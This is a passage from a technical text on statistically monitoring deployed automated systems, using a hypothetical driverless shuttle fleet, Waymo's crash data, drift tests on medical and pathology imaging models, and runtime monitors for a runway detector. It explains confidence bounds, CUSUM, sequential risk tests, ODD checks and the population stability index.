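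Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If the operator acts only on the third collision, false alarms drop to 8%, but the fleet with twice the collision rate passes 68% of the time. Only more trips can reduce both errors. Over ten million trips, a rule that acts on the sixteenth collision has a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the fleet with twice the collision rate passes 16% of the time. At 1,000 trips a day, ten million trips take 27 years.

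An approver might instead ask how many trips without a collision would show that the fleet meets its target. If the true rate produces m collisions on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ᵐ, which falls to 5% when m is 3.0. A fleet with no collisions in three million trips therefore has a 95% upper bound of one collision per million trips. A fleet of this size needs a little over eight years to make that many trips. One collision raises the requirement to 4.7 million trips, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

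These figures also show that a clean record proves little early on. After one million trips without an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is still three per million. The operator hasn't breached a threshold, but it hasn't demonstrated the claim either, and it would be wrong to report the lack of a breach as proof.

Counting missed detections shows much sooner whether the detector has deteriorated. In a reviewed sample of 1,000 night crossings, a detector with its baseline miss rate of 4% would miss about 40 people and would exceed the ceiling of 60 in fewer than one sample in 500. If hazy lenses raised the miss rate to 10%, it would miss about 100 people and almost always exceed the ceiling.

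The Poisson calculation underestimates how much collision counts vary in real fleets, because collisions can cluster. One defect in the shared software, or a wet month, can cause several within days. A fleet with an acceptable long-run rate would therefore have more windows with high counts than the formula predicts, and a worse fleet would have more windows with misleadingly low counts.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

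Waymo has driven enough miles to avoid most of these problems. Its safety page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives Waymo's crash rates per million miles. The crash counts are calculated from the published percentage reductions, and the intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

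| Outcome | Waymo crashes (approx.) | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |

Even the upper ends of the intervals are far below the benchmarks. The interval for serious crashes is wide because there were only three, and its top is more than ten times its bottom. But human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

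The benchmark involves more judgment than the crash counts do. Waymo takes human crashes from police records in the same areas and weights them by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. That is still a large reduction, but for an operator with a smaller margin, such a correction could determine whether it meets a threshold.

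Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, handled the reporting problem differently in *Rise of the machines*. They read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They considered only 22% definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, Waymo's rate is between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, again well below the human rate.

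The overall figure combines very different results from individual cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. Collision Repair Mag reported that the Austin result is based on only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer would change the result greatly. Small numbers can also make a fleet look safer than it is. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet that was only as safe as they are would have about a 15% chance of having none.

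A system can perform badly in a new city with little effect on its pooled results. Atlanta, for example, accounts for 3% of Waymo's miles. If Waymo's injury rate there had equalled the human benchmark instead of being 87% lower, its overall rate would have been about 77% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

Cumulative figures can hide the effect of new software in the same way. Waymo's previous update covered data through March 2026, and the fleet drove another 50.7 million miles in the following three months. If a software release in April had doubled the injury rate, the cumulative reduction would have slipped from 82% to about 79%. Those three months alone would have shown about 68 injury crashes instead of the 34 expected at the old rate, far more than chance would explain. Waymo groups all its software releases together, arguing that smaller portions of the data have less statistical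 power. That argument holds for rare outcomes such as serious injuries, but injury crashes of any kind are now frequent enough to compare quarterly.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because the company has driven too few miles on them, so it doesn't cover the freeway construction zones that led to one of Waymo's recalls. Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths either, again because it has driven too few miles.

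The serious-injury series also shows how a trend can appear without any change in the driving. The reported reduction was 92% at 170 million miles in Waymo's earlier update, 94% at 220 million in its June 2026 post and 95% at 271 million. If the human benchmark stayed about the same, all three figures are consistent with a total of roughly three crashes that did not grow as the miles increased. The latest miles may also be counted before the latest serious-injury crashes, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it has the police report it needs to classify an injury as serious.

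Other operators are harder to assess because most publish no mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) therefore compares the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Among crashes above a severity floor, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. But about half the driverless vehicles were empty. With someone on board, the figure was 44%, so Jang attributes about 42% of the gap to empty vehicles. This adjustment is imperfect because occupied cars may also drive different routes at different times. Waymo points out that its airbag figures show a similar reduction and don't depend on whether anyone is inside. Empty vehicles can distort shuttle figures too. If an operator counts empty runs to the depot as trips, its passenger injury rate will fall even though passengers are no safer.

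### When old exposure still counts

Suppose the shuttles have completed three million trips without an injury collision when the supplier discontinues their camera. The operator fits a new model and runs another 200,000 trips, again without an injury. If all the old trips count, the upper bound is 3.0 / 3.2, or 0.94 per million, and the fleet still meets its target. If none count, it is 3.0 / 0.2, or 15 per million. If each old trip counts as a tenth of a new one, it is 6 per million. The operator cannot tell from the collision record which weighting is right.

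*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the same problem for insurers pricing a fleet that moves into new conditions. Giving past trips less weight is a reasonable compromise, but the choice of weight can decide whether the fleet passes. The operator should therefore set the weight before conditions change and report the result with and without the old trips.

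It helps to decide separately for each claim whether the old record still counts. Counts of missed pedestrians have to start again with the new camera, but the camera doesn't affect how well the control room answers requests for help, so that record can continue. The operator can also replay old recordings through the new system. If the two cameras differ only in colour, the replay might show that the detector misses the same people as before, which would be a good reason to keep part of the old exposure. A replay can't cover situations that the old shuttles never recorded.

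When traffic changes, as with the longer evening service, the operator can keep the old data and reweight it, because old night crossings are still evidence about night crossings. Reweighting fails for anything the old data doesn't contain, such as electric scooters that have only just arrived in town.

### Many indicators and many checks

An operator usually monitors more than one indicator, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose it tests 20 independent indicators at the 5% level, meaning that each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The chance that none of them raises a false alarm is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so each round of checks has a 64% chance of producing at least one.

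The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% among the indicators and tests each at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even if the indicators are related, as they usually are. Hazy lenses, for example, would raise both camera misses and joint misses. However, the correction makes real problems easier to miss. In a sample of 1,000 night crossings, a 5% test raises an alarm at about 51 misses and a 0.25% test at 59. If the true miss rate has risen from 4% to 5.5%, the 5% test detects the rise 73% of the time and the 0.25% test only 31%.

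An operator can do better by checking twice. It keeps the sensitive limit of 51, but when a sample exceeds it, staff review another 1,000 crossings before anyone declares a breach. Both samples exceed the limit by chance about 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the time, the same as under the strict test, while after the rise to 5.5% both exceed it 53% of the time. The second review takes staff time only after a first alarm, but it adds a delay, so it isn't suitable for an indicator where another week of exposure could injure somebody.

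Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. An indicator tested every week at the 5% significance level, on new data each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### Adding up small excesses

Testing each week separately also wastes information, because a run of slightly bad weeks is stronger evidence than any one of them. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which carries the excess from one period to the next:

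Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), starting from S₀ = 0

Here xₜ is the number of events in period t and k is an allowance. The score S rises when xₜ is above k and falls when xₜ is below k, but never drops below zero. The alarm goes off when S reaches a limit h.

In this invented example, staff review 50 night crossings a week. They should find an average of 2 misses a week at the 4% baseline and 5 when the lenses are hazy. The operator sets k at 3, between these averages, and h at 5. The lenses become hazy after week 5.

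| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The four misses in week 3 raise the score to 1, and a normal week 4 brings it back to zero. From week 6 the excess builds up, and the alarm comes in week 9, four weeks after the change. No single week looks alarming, and an operator who acted only on seven or more misses in one week would not yet have acted.

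Raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection. The next table shows the average number of weeks until an alarm, assuming that the weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution and the score starts at zero.

| Rule | Miss rate 4% (false alarm) | Miss rate 6% | Miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with h = 3 | 37 | 7 | 2 |
| CUSUM with h = 5 | 190 | 15 | 3 |
| CUSUM with h = 7 | 890 | 25 | 4 |
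| Seven or more misses in one week | 220 | 30 | 4 |

Raising h from 3 to 7 makes false alarms about 24 times rarer and delays detection of hazy lenses by only two weeks. The time to detect a small deterioration grows much more, from 7 weeks to 25. The weekly rule has about as many false alarms as CUSUM with h = 5 but takes twice as long to detect a rise to 6%.

A sensible value of h depends on what happens after an alarm. One false alarm every 37 weeks is no great burden if somebody just wipes a lens and checks a few recordings, but it is if the fleet stops running. The operator also has to allow for the other indicators, because 20 independent indicators with h = 5 and similar behaviour would together produce a false alarm about every ten weeks.

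Reviewing more crossings shortens the delay. If staff looked at 50 crossings a day instead of 50 a week, the numbers in the table would be in days instead of weeks, for false alarms as well as detections. The operator could then raise h to make false alarms rarer, giving up some of the faster detection.

### A test that stays valid under constant checking

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator must assume something about how the counts vary to know how often that will happen. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the operator checks or what form the drift takes.

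Ordinary statistical tests become unreliable when they are repeated as new data arrive. To show this, researchers generated data with a known average and computed a standard lower confidence bound designed to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound stayed within that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as new data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at some point soon rose above 10%. Checking a dashboard every morning and acting on the first bad result raises the risk of a false alarm in the same way.

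Their own test works on risk, the average loss per case. For the shuttle's detector the loss is 1 for a missed person and 0 for a person found, so the risk is simply the miss rate. The operator takes these steps:

1. From the acceptance test, compute an upper bound on the risk at release.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase that would be acceptable.
3. After each reviewed case, compute a lower bound on the average risk in service so far, using a method that holds at all times simultaneously.
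4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If the risk has never exceeded its permitted level, the probability that this alarm ever goes off is at most a limit the operator chooses, such as 5%. The method requires only that the loss has a maximum and that the cases are independent. They may not be independent when, for example, glare hides several people in a row.

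The tolerance separates this test from those that look for any change in the data. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and set an alarm for a ten-point rise in the error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. In another experiment, on photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog reliably made performance significantly worse. A test for any change in the data would have reported the harmless distortions too.

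For the shuttles, the upper bound on the night-time miss rate is 5.4%. Adding a tolerance of 2 points puts the alarm line at 7.4%, so a true miss rate of 7% might never trigger the alarm, even though the safety case allows only 6%. The line is this high because the acceptance test included only 1,000 night crossings. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit instead of a comparison with the miss rate at release. The fixed limit is the better choice here because the operator's 6% comes from the safety case.

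A simplified test of the same family shows why constant checking need not cause more false alarms. The operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 10/6 for each missed person and by 90/94 for each person found, and raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20. As long as the true miss rate is 6% or less, the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to one in 20, however long the test runs. With hazy lenses and a 10% miss rate, the score grows by about 1.2% per crossing and reaches 20 after roughly 250 reviewed crossings. At 50 a week, that takes five weeks, compared with three for CUSUM with h = 5. CUSUM is faster partly because it will eventually raise a false alarm even at a steady 6% miss rate, while this test keeps the chance of ever doing so to at most one in 20.

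A long record of good performance delays the alarm, because the test with drifting data tracks the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines running risk this way and proposes a version of the test that needs fewer correct answers. Suppose the shuttles run for 50 weeks at 4%, with 2,500 reviewed crossings, before the lenses become hazy and the rate rises to 10%. The running average then takes another 1,250 crossings, or 25 weeks, to reach 6%, even if the operator knows every rate exactly. Old exposure hides the recent change, as it does in the pooled Waymo figure.

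As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. CUSUM achieves something similar by never letting its score fall below zero. Running so many tests weakens the guarantee, because they will eventually produce a false alarm. With an error level of δ for each test, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases. An operator who wants that average to be at least 10,000 reviewed crossings has to set δ at 0.0001, and in the simplified version the score must then reach 10,000 instead of 20. At a 10% miss rate, that takes about 770 crossings, or 15 weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another change detector for the same problem and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger, so at a 7% miss rate the wait would be much longer.

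## Checking whether operating conditions still match the design

Reviewing footage to count missed pedestrians takes staff time. Recording the conditions in which the shuttles drive takes much less, because the trip logs already hold the hour, speed and position. The operator can compare these with the approved conditions every day. This comparison can quickly show that conditions have changed, but not whether the change has made the shuttles more dangerous.

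### Writing the ODD as limits a program can check

"Light rain only" has to become a number before a program can check it. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) groups the usual attributes of an ODD into road type, traffic, weather and light, and geography. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), an international standard, arranges such attributes in a hierarchy and sets requirements for writing them down. However, ISO leaves out how to monitor them. For the shuttles, the limits might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

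| Attribute | Limit | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Road | The approved loop | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Speed | 25 km/h, or 15 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |
| Light | Day, or night with the street lights on | Light sensor |
| Rain | 2.5 mm per hour | Rain sensor |
| Snow | None | Snow detector that uses the camera |

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the range of each attribute from the rules that connect attributes. For example, the speed limit depends on the rain because wet roads lengthen the braking distance. The ranges are often obvious, but engineers can find the rules almost impossible to define in advance, such as when they depend on the weather.

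An ODD can also contain conditions that nothing measures. Dario and colleagues wrote the ODD of their runway detector partly as six numerical ranges. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll more than 10 degrees to either side. The ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain, but their program checked only the six ranges because their images came without weather data. An operator should therefore check which sensor or record covers each condition in the ODD.

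### Counting exits from the ODD

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the safe stop a vehicle makes after leaving its ODD. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) develops a safety argument for this manoeuvre, using the example of automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. The claim is that a truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. To support this, the developer has to show that the truck reads the conditions correctly, recognises that they are no longer permitted, and then carries out the manoeuvre. One suggested SPI is the share of real snowfalls that the truck fails to detect (the false negative rate).

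The shuttle operator could apply this argument by tracking ODD exits per 1,000 km, the time each shuttle spends outside the ODD before it stops safely, and the share of exits that the shuttle didn't detect. The time outside includes the time needed to detect the exit. If the snow detector needs 30 seconds to confirm snow, a shuttle at 18 km/h travels 150 metres outside its ODD before it begins to respond.

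The number of recorded exits can be misleading by itself. Suppose the fleet drives 8,000 km in a winter month and runs into snow 18 times. The detector misses a third of these, so the logs show 12 exits, or 1.5 per 1,000 km. The next month, the fleet drives the same distance and runs into snow just as often, but the detector has deteriorated and misses half. The logs now show 9 exits, or 1.1 per 1,000 km, which looks like an improvement. The operator needs an independent record, such as data from the nearest weather station, to discover that the detector got worse.

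Unnoticed exits from the operational design domain (ODD) are also the most dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a fault then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely may depend on luck.

A sharp limit can cause the opposite problem of too many recorded exits. In an example from the same source, a vehicle is outside its ODD whenever the delay on its radio link exceeds 250 milliseconds. If successive readings are 240, 255, 248, 252, 246 and 251, the vehicle leaves its ODD three times. If the operator instead counts the vehicle as back inside only after a clearly better reading, such as 200 milliseconds, the same readings produce one exit. The operator should set this rule before counting exits, because changing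 it later would create a false trend.

### Deriving the boundary from recorded data

A written operational design domain (ODD) can only be a coarse description, and it leaves out most of what affects a detector. Abrecht and colleagues note that fully describing a single junction would mean specifying the lighting and the colour and texture of every object, and that the combinations are practically infinite at the pixel level. Another approach is to collect data from operation and draw the boundary around that data.

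Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, do this in the following steps:

1. Each recorded state, such as a combination of speed, height and distance, becomes an anchor point. Near-duplicates count once.
2. Each anchor gets a bell-shaped score, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The bells are narrower where data are sparse.
3. A new state gets a combined score from all the anchors, 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂ and so on are the individual scores. Two anchors that each give 0.5 produce 0.75.
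4. The state is inside the boundary if its combined score reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on recordings held back for this purpose, so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of valid states, such as 10%.

If the developer also has examples of states that must stay outside the design conditions, the program shrinks the bell curves near them until the states' scores are low enough to exclude them.

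The method was tested on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true operational design domain (ODD) was known, with 622,110 anchors for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. More than 99% of the test states inside the data-derived boundary were also inside the true ODD, but at the 10% setting the boundary contained only 59% of the valid test states for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones. The recorded aircraft had never been in large parts of the permitted range. Half of the test states came from across the whole range, so a real aircraft that mostly repeats familiar manoeuvres would fall outside the boundary less often.

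Drawing the smallest convex shape around all the data is simpler, but the shape also covers gaps where no data exist. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data, the convex shape still accepted 54.7% of the test points there. Their own method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had the removed points as examples of what to exclude.

A data-derived boundary shows the conditions the system has operated in, which may differ from the conditions in which it is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous conditions in the recordings stay inside the boundary and that valid conditions missing from the recordings fall outside it. Suppose the shuttle developer recorded from April to September and captured only two rainy nights, along with one sleet shower that a test driver drove through. The data-derived boundary would exclude most rainy nights, which the written ODD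 permits, and include some sleet, which the written ODD forbids.

Dario and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their training data. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or about 64%, met the position and attitude limits of the ODD. They removed the rest before training. If they had kept those images, a boundary based on the training set would have been much wider than the written one in some directions.

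The operator needs both the written ODD, which determines where the shuttles may drive, and the data-derived boundary, which shows where there is evidence about how they perform. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the gap between them as a part of the ODD that the model does not adequately cover. A useful indicator is the share of driving time that the shuttles spend in this gap. If it rises from 2% in summer to 15% in November, the shuttles are still driving where they are allowed to, but more of their driving is in conditions with little test evidence.

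### The population stability index

Neither boundary helps when permitted, familiar conditions become more or less common, as with the longer evening service. Banks have a similar problem with credit scores. A bank may need 12 months to find out whether a customer it scores today defaults, so in the meantime it checks whether its applicants still resemble the people whose data it used to build the model. The most widely used measure of this resemblance is the population stability index. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) compares the index with several alternatives.

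To calculate it, the operator divides the cases into groups and compares each group's share at approval, qⱼ, with its share now, pⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

No term can be negative, so a rise in one group can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change.

For the shuttles, the groups are day and night crossings. When the town extends the evening service, night crossings rise from 10% to 30%:

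- day: (0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70 / 0.90) = 0.05
- night: (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30 / 0.10) = 0.22

The index is 0.27, which counts as a large change, and the overall miss rate rises from 1.3% to 1.9%.

If the timetable stays the same and the lenses become hazy instead, the shares are still 90% and 10%. Both terms of the index are then zero, so the index is zero, although the overall miss rate again rises to 1.9%.

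| Situation | Night share | Index | Day miss rate | Night miss rate | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 10% | 0 | 1% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Longer evening service | 30% | 0.27 | 1% | 4% | 1.9% |
| Hazy lenses | 10% | 0 | 1% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Both | 30% | 0.27 | 1% | 10% | 3.7% |

The separate day and night figures show the cause, because only the night share changes in the second row and only the night-time miss rate changes in the third.

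When both change, as in the last row, the overall rate rises by 2.4 percentage points. The longer service and the haze would each add 0.6 points on their own. The other 1.2 points arise because the extra night crossings take place with hazy lenses. Cleaning the lenses would therefore lower the overall rate by 1.8 points, three times as much as under the old timetable.

A reliable night-time figure may require a different sample. If staff review 1,000 crossings at random, only about 100 will be at night. An alarm set at eight misses would then have a false-alarm rate of about 5% and would fail to detect the hazy lenses about one time in five. If staff reviewed 500 night crossings and 500 day crossings instead, they would almost never fail to detect the haze. They would then have to weight the two figures by actual traffic to get the overall rate.

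The index also doesn't show whether conditions have become harder or easier. If a fleet approved with 30% night crossings moved to 10%, the index would again be 0.27, even though the miss rate would fall from 1.9% to 1.3%.

It also depends on the sample size and the number of groups. With ten equal groups and only 50 crossings, the index averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed, so the operator would regularly see apparent drift. With 1,000 crossings, the average is about 0.01. Using fewer groups reduces this noise but hides changes within each group. For example, if crossings moved from early evening to midnight, an index with only day and night groups would stay at zero. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend testing the ungrouped data as well, as an early warning.

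A change in how the operator measures something can look like a change in the thing itself. In one of their examples, a new lender checks everybody's credit record, which makes every customer look riskier even though nobody's risk has changed. Similarly, if the shuttles use a light sensor to classify crossings as "night" and the sensor gets dirty, the recorded share of night crossings rises even though the traffic stays the same.

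### Testing images and internal features

A two-sample test uses the values themselves instead of grouping them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one number per case, such as an image's brightness. For every possible brightness, it compares the share of old images below that level with the share of new ones, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. With 500 images from each period, a gap of more than about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level. If every night image is darker than every day image, the longer evening service produces a gap of 0.20.

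With very large samples, such tests flag changes too small to matter. If the night share rose from 10% to 10.3% over 100,000 crossings, a standard test would rate the difference highly significant, because chance alone would produce one that large less than once in 500 tries. But the overall miss rate would rise only from 1.30% to 1.31%, and the stability index would be about 0.0001. Du Pisanie and colleagues see problems with both ways of reading a result, because rules of thumb have little statistical basis and significance tests are hard to use with large samples.

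Testing one attribute at a time also misses changes in how attributes combine. Suppose 10% of crossings take place at night and 10% in the rain. If the rain shifts from day to night, both shares stay the same, so separate tests detect no change, even though the shuttles now meet many more people on dark, wet streets.

An operator can test many features together by training a classifier to distinguish old cases from new ones. If the classifier does better than chance on cases it hasn't seen, the data have changed. Another method, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar cases are within each period with how similar they are across the two.

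Neither method works well on raw pixels, so analysts usually apply them to the model's internal features, the list of numbers a neural network computes from an image before it gives an answer. This requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier may not allow. It can also miss things the network never learned to represent. If a detector treats scooter riders as pedestrians, for example, its features may be much the same for both.

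| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | Sensible groups with enough cases in each | Changes within a group |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | One number per case | Changes in how attributes combine |
| Classifier that separates old from new | Many cases, some held back for testing | Small changes, if data are few |
| Distances between internal features | Access to the model | Changes the model does not represent |

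These tests can be run without knowing whether the model's answers are correct, so they are fast and inexpensive but cannot measure harm. A test on the images would probably detect the hazy lenses, which the day/night index cannot detect, but it would probably respond just as strongly to a new camera whose slightly different colours do no harm.

### When inputs shift but performance does not

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the arrival of COVID-19 as an early natural experiment. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after the disease appeared. Their model looked for 14 kinds of abnormality, and they measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A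 perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The AUC, averaged over the 14 abnormalities, stayed about the same through the first wave, but a drift test that combined image features with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the inputs as well as performance. When they changed the mix of patients from different hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual abnormalities changed more, so a stable average can hide a problem with one disease.

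The same experiments show that drift tests can be more sensitive to some changes than to others. With 4,000 images in each set, the combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test needed a 40% increase in the share of men to reach significance with 4,000 images, and never came close to significance with 500. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

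In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) study a model that compares a microscope image of tissue with two short descriptions, one of a tumour and one of normal tissue, and picks the closer match. The reference images came from three hospitals that used the same scanner. Guan and Zhou then drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which had different scanners and staining. They measured how far the model's internal features had shifted from the reference, as a multiple of the normal variation between reference batches.

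| Site | Maximum mean discrepancy | Mahalanobis distance | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth hospital | About 25 times normal | About 130 times normal | About −0.25 |
| Fifth hospital | About 25 times normal | About 270 times normal | +0.03 to +0.06 |

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new data are from the centre of the old data, relative to the old data's spread. The fifth hospital's images had shifted twice as far as the fourth's by this measure, yet the model performed slightly better on them than on the reference images. At the fourth hospital, the model's AUC fell by about 0.25, half the difference between perfect performance and guessing. Guan and Zhou call input shift "unsigned" because it measures how much the images have changed, but not whether the change helps or hurts performance.

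The large multiples make the comparison look more precise than it is. A random batch of reference images differs from the full reference set mainly by chance, and larger batches would reduce that difference and increase the multiples. A value of 25 therefore means that the shift is easy to detect, not that it is 25 times more serious. The study shows that a large shift can be harmless, so a drift alarm isn't proof of harm. The 40 batches come from only two hospitals, however, so the study can't show how often large shifts are harmless.

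Guan and Zhou also tracked the model's average confidence in its answers. Confidence fell at the hospital where performance got worse and rose at the other. This is promising, but with only two hospitals the agreement could be a coincidence.

An operator should use most drift alarms as a reason to measure performance. Kore and colleagues recommend this where correct diagnoses are expensive to obtain, because a hospital then pays for a full evaluation only when the inputs have changed. The operator should also run some evaluations without waiting for an alarm, since harm can occur without measured drift, as with the hazy lenses and the day/night index. If the share of night crossings changes, however, the shuttle operator can recalculate the overall miss rate from the existing day and night rates, provided that those rates haven't changed.

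### Scoring monitors that reject single inputs

Drift tests compare many cases, often over days or weeks. A runtime monitor judges one input at a time and decides whether the system may use the model's answer. If the monitor rejects it, the system does something more cautious, such as slowing down or handing control to a pilot. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three scores for such monitors:

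- safety gain, the hazard that the monitor removes;
- residual hazard, the hazard that remains despite the monitor;
- availability cost, the useful operation lost because of the monitor.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. The safety gain can be negative, since a needless rejection can cause harm, as when a car brakes hard on a motorway. To calculate the scores, engineers need a labelled test set that represents the ODD, and they have to decide how much harm or lost service follows from each mistake. The results apply only to the model and ODD tested.

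Dario and colleagues used a simple version for their runway detector. An image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. The safety gain is the share of all images that are errors and rejected by the monitor, and the residual hazard is the share that are errors and accepted. The availability cost is the share that the detector handles correctly but the monitor rejects.

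The study compared three monitors. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude. The image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. The internal monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejected answers whose internal values fell outside that range. The table gives the results on 2,212 ordinary test images. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

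| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Safety gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 4.1% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 3.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 2.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 8.2% |

Together the monitors stop about half of the errors. Dario and colleagues point out that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the monitors' separate gains, so the monitors catch different problems. But the combination also rejects 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have stopped 41% of the errors. The error rate among accepted images is still 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Only the internal monitor does much better than random rejection, with nearly twice the safety gain.

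This comparison is a slightly unfair test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to keep the system within the conditions that the safety case covers. The monitor should reject an image from outside those conditions even if the detector gets it right. But an operator can't claim on this evidence that the monitor makes the remaining answers much more reliable.

Dario and colleagues also tested the monitors on their degraded images, including some they had made brighter. At the highest brightness, the image monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it rejected every image, including the 39.5% that the detector had handled correctly. With the mildest noise, it rejected almost every image, though the detector was right on 68% of them. But with medium frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 39% of images, and the monitor stopped only about a sixth of those failures.

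The internal monitor did poorly on degraded images. With the heaviest noise, the detector failed on 82% of images, and the monitor stopped only 6% of those failures. Dario and colleagues suggest that the noise disturbs the monitor as well as the detector, since both depend on the same network. They recommend filtering out degraded images first and using the internal monitor on the rest. They also conclude that all these monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

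### Single images or groups of images

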